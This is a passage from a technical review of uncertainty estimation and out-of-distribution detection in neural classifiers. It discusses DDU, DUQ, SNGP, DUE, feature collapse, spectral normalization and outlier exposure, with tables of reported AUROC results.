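Mukhoti and colleagues made each ambiguous digit in Dirty-MNIST by mixing the codes of two MNIST digits in an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it) and decoding the mixture. They then drew several labels for each image at random from the class probabilities of an ensemble of digit classifiers, and used disagreement within the ensemble to remove junk images. The training set has 120,000 images, half ordinary and half ambiguous.

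They trained three networks on it and tested how well each score told the digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing.

| Network | Softmax entropy, AUROC | Feature density, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 (deep, no residual connections) | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Softmax entropy did about equally well with every network. All three were well calibrated on the digits, with errors between 2.1% and 2.3%. Density was nearly perfect with the ResNet but worse than entropy with LeNet. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this difference to feature collapse in LeNet and VGG-16.

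The test is easy in some respects. Images of clothing look very different from digits, and the ambiguity is synthetic. Other neural networks determine which images count as ambiguous and what their labels are. Digits that people wrote in haste might look different.

### Results on photographs

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the softmax entropy of their CIFAR-10 network, a Wide-ResNet, with other scores. They added Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, to the OOD sets. They averaged each single-network result over 25 training runs.

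| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Energy | 94.6% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| DDU feature density | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| Five networks, mutual information | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

Energy made almost no difference. DDU matched an ensemble that takes five times as much training, but its advantage over softmax entropy depends on the network. On house numbers, that advantage was 3.4 points for the Wide-ResNet and only 1.0 for a ResNet-50. It was larger with CIFAR-100 as the training set, where DDU scored 87.5%, compared with 77.4% for softmax entropy and 79.5% for the ensemble's entropy.

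The choice of covariance matters as much as the choice between density and entropy. With one covariance matrix for all classes, as in Lee and colleagues' score, the AUROC for house numbers rose to 98.4%, but for CIFAR-100 it fell from 91.3% to 82.9%, well below softmax entropy. Someone who compared the two versions only on house numbers would choose the worse one for CIFAR-100, which is the harder comparison.

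ImageNet-O is harder still. It contains images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes that ordinary classifiers confidently mistake for one of them, so softmax entropy should score poorly. For a ResNet-50, the 2021 preprint by Mukhoti and colleagues gives an AUROC of 50.7% for entropy, about chance, and 59.4% for DDU. The version published in 2023 gives 51.4% and 71.3%, which widens DDU's lead from 8.7 points to 19.9. The classification accuracies are identical in both versions, so the change probably comes from the scoring and not the networks.

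Mukhoti and colleagues also applied DDU to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. Softmax entropy was high along the edges of objects, where a pixel's class is ambiguous. In one photograph the network mislabelled a large patch. Density was low across the whole patch, but softmax entropy was not high throughout it. DDU took 264 milliseconds per pass, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three networks.

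Later work has mostly changed the density estimate. In 2025, Müller and Hein found that dividing feature vectors by their length improves Mahalanobis distance. In 2026, Li and colleagues compared several density estimates in the same ranking method, and nearest neighbours did better in every setting than a single normal distribution per class or a mixture of several. They were trying to detect misclassified inputs, not OOD inputs as such, so this doesn't show that nearest neighbours would improve DDU's OOD scores, but it does suggest that a single normal distribution per class is too crude.

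### Choosing which images to label

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the scores in active learning. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and used each score to choose five more at a time, up to 300, from an unlabelled pool. With a pool of ordinary digits, the network reached 90% accuracy after 245 labels using softmax entropy and after 160 using DDU's density. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 labels using mutual information and 185 using the entropy of its averaged prediction.

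They then filled the pool with 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy at 240 labels, while the softmax baseline never got above 50%. The baseline probably kept selecting ambiguous digits. With DDU, the density of ambiguous digits rises once a few of them are in the training set, so it starts selecting other digits.

A pool that is 98% ambiguous exaggerates the difference, which is smaller on ordinary digits. The difference on a real collection of scans would fall between the two. The ensemble's mutual information also did well on the ambiguous pool, but feature density from a VGG-16 did not, so density helps only if the network's features are suited to it.

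### Naming the cause for each input

In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) sort uncertain inputs into those that are OOD, those near a decision boundary, and those in regions where the classifier is known to make mistakes. The last category covers errors unrelated to a nearby boundary, such as a small group of images that the network consistently mislabels.

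Their method measures the density of a set of images around a new input $x$ with a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two feature vectors are close together. The density is the average value of the kernel over the set $D$:

$$p(x \mid D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\tilde x \in D} \kappa\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big)$$

An input is OOD if its density among the training images is below the lowest density of any training image. Each training image's density includes its own kernel, so an input far from every training image always falls below this threshold.

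For the other categories, Sun and colleagues take a validation set, labelled images that played no part in training, and divide it by true class and predicted class. With ten digits this makes a hundred groups, such as "1s that the classifier labelled 7". The confusion density matrix $P(x)$ holds the density of each group around $x$. It is a local version of the familiar confusion matrix, which counts such cases over a whole test set. If the classifier labels a new image $\hat c$, the two scores are

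$$T_{\text{boundary}}(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{c,c}(x), \qquad T_{\text{error}}(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{c,\hat c}(x)$$

Suppose the classifier labels the hasty stroke a 7. The stroke's boundary score is high when correctly classified 1s are close by. Its error score is high when nearby images include 1s or 9s that the classifier wrongly labelled 7. An input can score high on both.

Their toy example uses a linear classifier on the two moons dataset with two extra clusters, each on the wrong side of the boundary. The method marks points along the line as boundary cases and the extra clusters as error regions. Moving the line slightly could correct the boundary cases, but no straight line can handle the extra clusters, which need a different representation or model. OOD inputs need labelled data from their part of the input space.

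Sun and colleagues report F1 scores of 1.00 for OOD inputs, 0.96 for boundary cases and 0.92 for error regions on Dirty-MNIST, counting ambiguous digits as boundary cases and clothing as OOD. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that belong in the category) with recall (the share of the category that the method flags), and its maximum is 1.

The perfect OOD score is surprising because it came from a plain three-layer convolutional network, while the density of LeNet's features gave an AUROC of only 71.4% on the same pair of datasets. The networks are not identical, but a kernel can follow a cluster of any shape, while DDU fits a single ellipse to each cluster. Some of what Mukhoti and colleagues attribute to the features may therefore come from how the density was fitted.

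The score for error regions probably overstates how well the method works. Precision was 0.92 on a test set with equal numbers of correctly and wrongly classified images. Based on the reported precision and recall, the method wrongly flags about 8% of correctly classified images. If only one image in ten were misclassified, the same error rates would give a precision of about 55%. The categories also overlap, since ambiguous digits are often misclassified. Most of the error-region examples shown in the paper come from the ambiguous half of the data.

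Sun and colleagues used the categories to compare other uncertainty measures. Almost all of the 5% of inputs that an ensemble was most uncertain about were OOD, while Monte Carlo dropout ranked some OOD inputs among the most certain.

### Ambiguity and atypicality

Li and colleagues use the same division for a different purpose. Their method, DuFP, puts unlabelled test inputs in order so that people who check them find the classifier's mistakes early. It estimates a nearest-neighbour density for each class separately. Let $r_c(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to its $k_c$-th nearest neighbour within class $c$, where $k_c$ is a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the class's size. With $V_d$ for the volume of a ball of radius 1, the density is

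$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d\, r_c(z)^d}$$

Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities $\hat P(c \mid z)$. If $\hat c$ is the class that the network predicts and $c^*$ is its strongest rival, the two scores are

$$s_{\text{amb}} = \frac{\hat P(c^* \mid z)}{\hat P(\hat c \mid z)}, \qquad s_{\text{atyp}} = \frac{1}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)}$$

Ambiguity compares two classes, and atypicality measures how well the training data support the predicted class alone. Suppose there are 64 features and the classes are equally common. One input is at distance 0.50 from the predicted class and 0.52 from its rival, and another is at distances 1.20 and 1.248. Both have an ambiguity of 0.08 because the ratio of the distances is the same. Only atypicality, which differs by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{24}$, shows that the second input is far from the training data.

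DuFP takes the logarithm of both scores, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and adds them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality. The sum doesn't show which kind of uncertainty an input has, though the separate scores are still available. Because of the rescaling, an input's combined score also depends on the other inputs in the test set.

Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 22 other methods on four image and two text datasets, each in clean, corrupted and adversarial versions. They measured the average percentage of fault detection, which is high if the misclassified inputs come early in the order and about 50 for a random order. DuFP was best in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four.

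| Dataset | Softmax confidence | DuFP |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 51.6 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| House numbers, clean | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| House numbers, adversarial | 50.3 | 65.8 |

The gains on clean data are small, partly because there is little room for improvement. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 1,970 of the 10,000 test images, so even a perfect order would score only about 90. On the adversarial sets, half of which are images altered to fool the network, softmax confidence is no better than a random order, and the feature-based scores recover part of the lost performance. Heavily corrupted images are difficult for every method. On corrupted Fashion-MNIST, DuFP scored 55.9 and softmax confidence 54.8.

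Varying the weights shows how much each score contributes. Performance was usually best at an intermediate weight, with ambiguity as the main signal and atypicality as a correction. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best weight for atypicality was only 0.01, which Li and colleagues attribute to the large number of features and the small number of images per class. They measured only how well the scores identified misclassified inputs, and in a clean test set most of those are ordinary images near a boundary. The best weight for atypicality would probably be higher in a test that included shoes among the digits.

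## Feature collapse and how training tries to prevent it

A distance or density score can flag the shoe only if the feature extractor maps it away from the digits. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced the term feature collapse for cases where the extractor maps an OOD input onto the features of ID inputs.

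### Why training lets a classifier discard information

Their example has two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of $x_1$, with a few labels flipped by noise. As with the two Gaussian classes, a feature extractor can drop $x_2$ without losing accuracy. The point (1, 1000) then gets the same feature vector as (1, 0), although it lies about a thousand standard deviations from the data.

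Whether this is a fault depends on what $x_2$ means. A value of 1000 is alarming if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, so the network can't learn from them which changes matter. Forcing a network to respond to every change can also reduce accuracy, because some changes are irrelevant.

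Some training objectives reward collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) examine classifiers whose final layer is a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarities between feature vectors. The objective includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of the similarity matrix. For two training images with similarity $k$, the determinant is $1 - k^2$ (ignoring a small noise term), so the penalty is lowest when their feature vectors are identical.

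High accuracy does not rule out feature collapse. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two fully connected networks on the two-moons data, each with two hidden layers of 17 units. One also had a layer that compares the feature vector with a set of learned reference vectors. Both networks classified about 99% of the points correctly. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, however, the two classes overlapped in the plain network and were separated in the network with the extra layer. The plain network's linear final layer still separates the classes, so they must differ in some direction that the projection hides. The experiment included no OOD points, so the overlap shows only a risk of collapse.

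Mukhoti and colleagues compared LeNet, VGG-16 and a ResNet on digits and on clothing images, which were the OOD inputs. Feature density separated digits from clothing almost perfectly only in the ResNet. If a network maps a shirt to the same feature vector as a digit, the two must have the same density, so Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that there is no collapse when the densities of digits and clothing do not overlap, as in the ResNet. Overlapping densities, as in LeNet, do not prove collapse, because two distant feature vectors can have the same density.

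### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A feature extractor $f$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants $0 < L_1 \le L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The upper bound makes the features smooth, so a little noise cannot move them far. The lower bound makes them sensitive, so clearly different inputs get different features. Smoothness alone does not prevent collapse, because a function that returns the same vector for every input satisfies the upper bound for any $L_2$.

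Networks with residual connections offer a way to get both bounds. A residual block computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ consists of ordinary layers. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $c$, which means that $\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \le c \lVert x - x' \rVert$. The difference between two outputs is $(x - x') + (g(x) - g(x'))$. The second bracket is at most $c$ times as long as the first, so if $c < 1$ it cannot cancel it, and

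$$(1-c)\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

With $L$ blocks in a row, the factors become $(1-c)^L$ and $(1+c)^L$. The lower one shrinks fast.

| Constant $c$ | Lower factor, ten blocks | Upper factor, ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-10}$ | 613 |

A network can satisfy the condition with $c = 0.9$ and still map distant inputs to almost the same point. On the plane of the two Gaussian classes, let $g(x_1, x_2) = (0, -0.9x_2)$. Each block keeps $x_1$ and divides $x_2$ by ten, so after ten blocks the outlier (0, 10) lies $10^{-9}$ units from the ordinary ambiguous point (0, 0). A small $c$ gives a useful lower bound on distances, but it also keeps every block close to copying its input, which limits what the network can learn.

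### Spectral normalization

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses this result to justify spectral normalization of residual networks. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. After each training step, the method estimates the spectral norm $\hat\lambda$ of every weight matrix and, if it exceeds $c$, multiplies the matrix by $c/\hat\lambda$. With $c = 0.9$, a matrix that scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 then scales them by 0.9 and 0.15. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so a layer that applies the matrix and then a ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of at most $c$.

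For convolutions larger than one pixel, the usual estimate of the spectral norm is a lower bound, so the true norm can exceed $c$. Batch normalization also stretches its inputs. In trained ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) found that its Lipschitz constant was above 1 in 95% of channels and reached about 12, so they normalize those layers too.

### DUQ

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) take a different route in deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method that scores an input by its distance from the nearest class centre. Each class $k$ has a centre $e_k$ and a learned matrix $W_k$, and its output is

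$$K_k(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_k f(x) - e_k \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of the centre vector and $\sigma$ sets the scale of distance. The predicted class has the largest $K_k$, and a small maximum means high uncertainty. Training treats each $K_k$ as a separate yes-or-no prediction, and each centre follows a running average of its class's transformed feature vectors.

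To keep the features sensitive, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \left( \Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_k K_k(x) \Big\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

The two-sided penalty pushes the length of the gradient towards 1 at each training input, so the output should be neither too steep nor too flat. On two moons, a one-sided penalty on steepness alone left regions of high certainty far from the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty has no effect in directions orthogonal to the gradient. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, an output that depends only on $x_1$ can have a gradient of length 1 everywhere and still ignore $x_2$.

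The benefit of the penalty varied. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the distance output alone had an AUROC of 86.1% against house numbers, below the 90.6% of an ordinary softmax network. Adding the penalty raised the distance output's AUROC to 92.7%, but also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and increased the time per training epoch from 27 to 103 seconds. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, the best penalty setting raised the AUROC only from 94.8% to 95.5%, and the strongest lowered it to 93.4%.

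Even without feature collapse, DUQ cannot tell an ambiguous digit from an unfamiliar input. With distances in units of $\sigma$ and the class matrices ignored, $K = e^{-d^2/2}$. If the centres for 1 and 7 are 6 units apart, the hasty stroke halfway between them is 3 units from each and scores 0.011. A shoe that lies 3 units from the centre for 7 and farther from every other centre also scores 0.011. The scores match because DUQ keeps only the largest $K$, which does not show that the stroke has two equally close centres.

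Training could bring the centres closer together. For a stroke labelled 1 half the time and 7 half the time, the loss is lowest when both outputs are 0.5, which puts the stroke 1.18 units from each centre. Its score then rises to 0.5, but any unfamiliar image 1.18 units from a centre gets the same score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that DUQ learns to reduce its certainty between two overlapping Gaussian classes. They describe separating the two kinds of uncertainty as an open problem for DUQ, and *probly* (2026) still treats its score as total uncertainty, without splitting it into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

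### SNGP and DUE

Liu and colleagues combine spectral normalization with a Gaussian process output in their spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). They begin with a worst-case argument. If the labels of OOD inputs could be anything, the safest prediction for $K$ classes is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{ID})\,P(\text{ID} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\,\big(1 - P(\text{ID} \mid x)\big)$$

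The classifier therefore needs to estimate how likely the input is to be ID, and Liu and colleagues argue that this requires knowing the input's distance from the training data. But even the ideal prediction mixes the two uncertainties. If an image looks like a clear 7, with a confidence of 0.995, but has only a 50% chance of being ID, the formula gives 0.55. The hasty stroke, which is certainly ID, gets 0.5. The two cases differ in $P(\text{ID} \mid x)$, which the combined prediction does not show.

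SNGP approximates the Gaussian process by passing the feature vector through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random weights. Call the resulting vector $\Phi$. The logits are linear in $\Phi$, and each has a variance

$$v_k(x) = \Phi^\top \Big( I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})\, \Phi_i \Phi_i^\top \Big)^{-1} \Phi$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for example $i$. Far from the data, $\Phi$ resembles none of the $\Phi_i$ and the variance stays near 1. SNGP draws logits with this variance and averages the softmax probabilities, which lowers confidence where the variance is large.

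The variance depends on the network's predicted probabilities as well as the amount of data, because of the weights $p(1-p)$. If 100 training examples have the same $\Phi$ as the new input, the variance falls to 0.04 when the network gives them a probability of 0.5, but only to 0.50 when it gives them 0.99. Ambiguous training images therefore reduce the variance more than clear ones.

Liu and colleagues tested each part separately on a Wide-ResNet. They report the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is also 1, but the chance level depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test.

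| Network | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.835 | 0.745 | 0.882 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.859 | 0.745 | 0.879 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.887 | 0.746 | 0.876 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.905 | 0.801 | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.888 | 0.780 | 0.888 |

For models trained on CIFAR-100, neither normalization nor the Gaussian process helped alone, but together they beat the ensemble. Combining them also worked best on text. For BERT models trained to sort chatbot requests into 150 kinds, the AUROC for detecting requests of any other kind was 0.897 for the ordinary model, 0.922 with normalization, 0.941 with the Gaussian process and 0.969 with both.

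When Mukhoti and colleagues trained SNGP themselves, its advantage was less consistent. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 94.0% against house numbers and 91.1% against CIFAR-100, compared with 94.4% and 89.4% for softmax entropy. Trained on CIFAR-100, it was 8 points better than softmax entropy against house numbers and nearly 3 points worse against Tiny ImageNet. They also point out that sampling logits could in theory separate SNGP's two uncertainties, but this requires the covariance between classes, which SNGP does not model.

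Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) show a drawback of the random cosine features on one-dimensional data. In a gap with no training points, SNGP was very uncertain after training on 1,000 points but nearly certain after training on a million, because the number of cosines is fixed and enough data anywhere determines their weights precisely. Their method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points, a small set of learned locations in feature space that stand in for the training set. Its uncertainty in the gap stayed about the same as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, ten inducing points were enough, and the model ran only 3% slower than a softmax network.

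To show that the constraint matters, van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two older classifiers of this kind with and without it. With house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, the constraint raised one classifier's AUROC from 49.8% (chance) to 95.9% and the other's from 87.6% to 95.8%. But the unconstrained versions used a VGG-19 and the constrained ones a Wide-ResNet with spectral normalization, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the constraint.

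### Residual connections or normalization

Mukhoti and colleagues separated the two ingredients better by training the same architecture with and without spectral normalization. The table gives the AUROC of feature density.

| Network and training set | OOD set | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.9% | 91.3% |
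| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 86.4% |

Normalization usually changed the result by less than two points, and it did almost nothing for VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity, which comes from the residual connections, matters more than smoothness. This is plausible, but VGG-16 is also a weaker classifier, with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 96.0%, which may partly explain the difference in density scores.

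On CIFAR-100, normalization also raised the AUROC of softmax entropy from 77.4% to 85.4% with house numbers as the out-of-distribution data. This gain was larger than any it gave density in these tests, so normalization may do more than prevent collapse.

### Real ResNets break the guarantee

Three of the researchers who developed both DUQ and DUE later helped to show that the theory does not apply to the networks people use. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from a space into one with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. The Wide-ResNet turns a CIFAR image of 3,072 numbers into 640 features, so at any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small step leaves the features unchanged to first order. Many tiny steps in such directions can lead far from the starting image while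 barely changing the features. A thousand steps of length 0.01 can cover a distance of 10 and change the features by on the order of 0.1, and ten thousand steps of length 0.001 can cover the same distance with a tenth of that change.

The other departure is the constant $c$, which earlier methods typically set between 3 and 6 because this worked better, according to Smith and colleagues. When $c$ is 1 or more, a block may learn $g(x) = -x$ and so map every input to zero. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged that convolutional layers needed a looser bound than their theorem allows, and had asked whether some other mechanism was at work.

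Smith and colleagues propose an explanation based on spatial frequency. Gradual shading is low-frequency, and a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel is high-frequency. When a ResNet shrinks an image, it applies a convolution and then drops pixels, which loses fine patterns and keeps coarse ones. Smith and colleagues prove that a residual block preserves a fixed fraction of the distance between the coarse parts of two images, provided that $c < 1$ and the difference between the images consists mostly of low frequencies.

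On Fashion-MNIST, the low-frequency condition held for 86% of the inputs but only 18% to 54% of the feature maps inside the network. The proof needs $g$ to shrink coarse distances, and this held much more often. It held in every case with $c < 1$, in 92% to 100% of cases with $c = 6$ (depending on the block), and in 86% to 100% of cases without spectral normalization. Coarse distances may therefore survive mainly because of the residual architecture and ordinary training, which agrees with the small effect of normalization in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests.

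Smith and colleagues could still construct collapsed pairs, images that lie far apart but have nearly the same features. Their algorithm takes random steps away from an image and removes from each step the part that would change the features. When they added a filter after every block to remove fine patterns, the algorithm no longer found coarse changes that preserved the features, but the filters greatly reduced accuracy.

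Mukhoti and colleagues cite this paper to support the claim that spectral normalization makes networks bi-Lipschitz. The paper supports only the weaker claim about coarse patterns, and its first theorem rules out the bi-Lipschitz property for any network that shrinks its input, including the one Mukhoti and colleagues use.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's gradient penalty with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction, which provides the guarantee the penalty lacks. According to a theorem by Smith and colleagues, such a network must produce at least as many features as there are numbers in the input. This requirement is easy to meet for small images but computationally demanding for large photographs.

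### Distances between images

Even a perfect guarantee that a feature extractor preserves distances between images would not help if those distances don't reflect meaningful differences. For example, suppose a digit made of 50 white pixels (value 1) on a black background (value 0) is moved until it covers none of its former pixels. The moved digit is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units from the original, while a completely black image is only $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ units away. A feature extractor that preserved pixel distances exactly would therefore put the black image closer to the original than the moved digit is.

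Liu and colleagues anticipated this objection by stating their condition in terms of a distance that reflects meaning. The later, longer account of SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), requires a "suitable" distance, such as one based on similarity of meaning between sentences. But spectral normalization limits stretching in ordinary Euclidean distance, so this reply describes the right goal without showing that the method reaches it.

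*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* objects to Lipschitz constraints altogether. It cites a theorem that the outputs of a function with a small Lipschitz constant concentrate around their mean, and infers that a smaller constant means more collapse. The inference is weak because dividing every feature by ten shrinks both the constant and the spread of the outputs tenfold but leaves the ranking of all distances unchanged. The paper's practical objection, that spectral normalization ties a method to residual networks, is stronger.

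### Performance on corrupted inputs

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether these scores predict mistakes as images gradually get worse. They corrupted CIFAR photographs in 15 ways at five severity levels, and used a driving simulator to vary the time of day and the weather. AUROC here measures how well each score separates wrong predictions from right ones.

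| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 85.3% |
| DUQ | 77.3% | training failed | training failed |
| DDU's density | 67.3% | 63.5% | 46.7% |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats softmax entropy, although it was marginally behind on the driving data. DDU's density did worst, and on the driving data it was below chance, so misclassified pixels tended to have slightly higher density than correctly classified ones.

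The test is harsh on DDU because it uses only the method's density score and leaves out softmax entropy, which DDU relies on for ambiguous inputs. A slightly blurred photograph near a decision boundary can easily be misclassified while its density stays normal. Postels and colleagues acknowledge that single-pass methods remain competitive at detecting OOD inputs, but their results show that a user can't take high density as a sign that the answer is right.

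Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraints on MNIST, using rotated digits as the shifted data. If the constraints work as intended, stronger ones should give better uncertainty. For DUQ, the rank correlation between constraint strength and uncertainty quality was −0.83. The only clear positive correlation was 0.96, for MIR, which makes the network reconstruct its input from its features instead of preserving distances. Postels and colleagues suspect that the problem is the use of Euclidean distance between images. The experiment is a weaker test of DDU and SNGP because it used a small multilayer perceptron, and the paper doesn't mention residual connections. Without them, spectral normalization gives no lower bound on distances between features.

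### Tests from 2026

Recent experiments have mostly found small effects. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applied DDU to classifiers that read imagined movements from brain signals. Normalizing all the convolutional layers, instead of only the last one before the output, made no significant difference to OOD detection. Both versions had at least one constrained layer, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of removing the constraint.

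*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) found higher entropy on out-of-distribution images with SNGP than with an ordinary ResNet-18. SNGP changes both the feature extractor and the output layer, so either change could be responsible.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) isolates the effect of the constraint better by keeping a small convolutional network's design otherwise fixed while adding spectral normalization, then a residual connection. The network was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, and an ensemble of final layers shared its frozen features. With both additions, the AUROC of the ensemble's mutual information rose from 54.4% to 62.8% against house numbers and improved modestly against the other five CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROC of a score that uses no labels stayed below chance on house numbers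 and rose only from 45.6% to 50.5% on the unseen classes. The constraint helped, but an AUROC of 62.8% is far too low for a useful detector. The paper attributes the label-free score's failure to the quality of the features, not to how well they preserve distances.

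## Training on examples from outside the distribution

Constraints on the feature extractor are meant to keep the shoe's features away from those of the digits, even though the network was not trained on shoes. A more direct approach is to also train on pictures from outside the distribution. Ordinary cross-entropy sets no target where there are no training data, but a second loss term can set one for these pictures.

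### Lowering confidence on outliers

Three methods share the objective

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\ln q_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(x')\big]$$

where $q_k(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, $x'$ is an outlier and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. They differ in the penalty $\ell$ and in the outliers they use.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the cross-entropy between the network's output and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes, $\ell = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln q_k(x')$, as the penalty. Hein and colleagues use the logarithm of the softmax confidence, $\ell = \max_k \ln q_k(x')$, in a method they call confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Both penalties are lowest when every class gets a probability of $1/K$.

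CEDA's outliers are noise. Half are random pixels and half are training images with their pixels shuffled, and Hein and colleagues blur both and stretch the contrast. Their second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), also searches the surroundings of each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and applies the penalty there:

$$\ell = \max_{\lVert u - x' \rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \ln q_k(u)$$

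The condition under the first maximum means that no pixel may change by more than 0.3. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD set | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

Neither method increased the test error. ACET fixed the failure on altered noise, and both methods helped a great deal on images of house numbers. Neither helped on CIFAR-100, where the average confidence was 0.764 both before and after ACET. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles that of the training images. Their theorem about ReLU networks still applies to ACET, but the median factor by which noise images had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from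 8.1 to 45.3.

Outlier exposure uses real pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers for ten epochs with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every picture that also appears in the CIFAR sets. Averaged over the other collections they used for testing, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. The method also worked on text, raising the AUROC for a classifier of film reviews from 61.6% to 89.3% with Wikipedia sentences as outliers.

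### Why a uniform target merges the two kinds of uncertainty

With outlier exposure, it is possible to work out the ideal output at any point. Let $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of the training data and the outliers. The loss at $x$ is lowest when

$$q_k(x) = r\, p(k \mid x) + \frac{1 - r}{K}, \qquad r = \frac{f_{\text{in}}(x)}{f_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda f_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

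This has the same form as the worst-case prediction behind SNGP, with $r$ as the measure of how familiar the input is.

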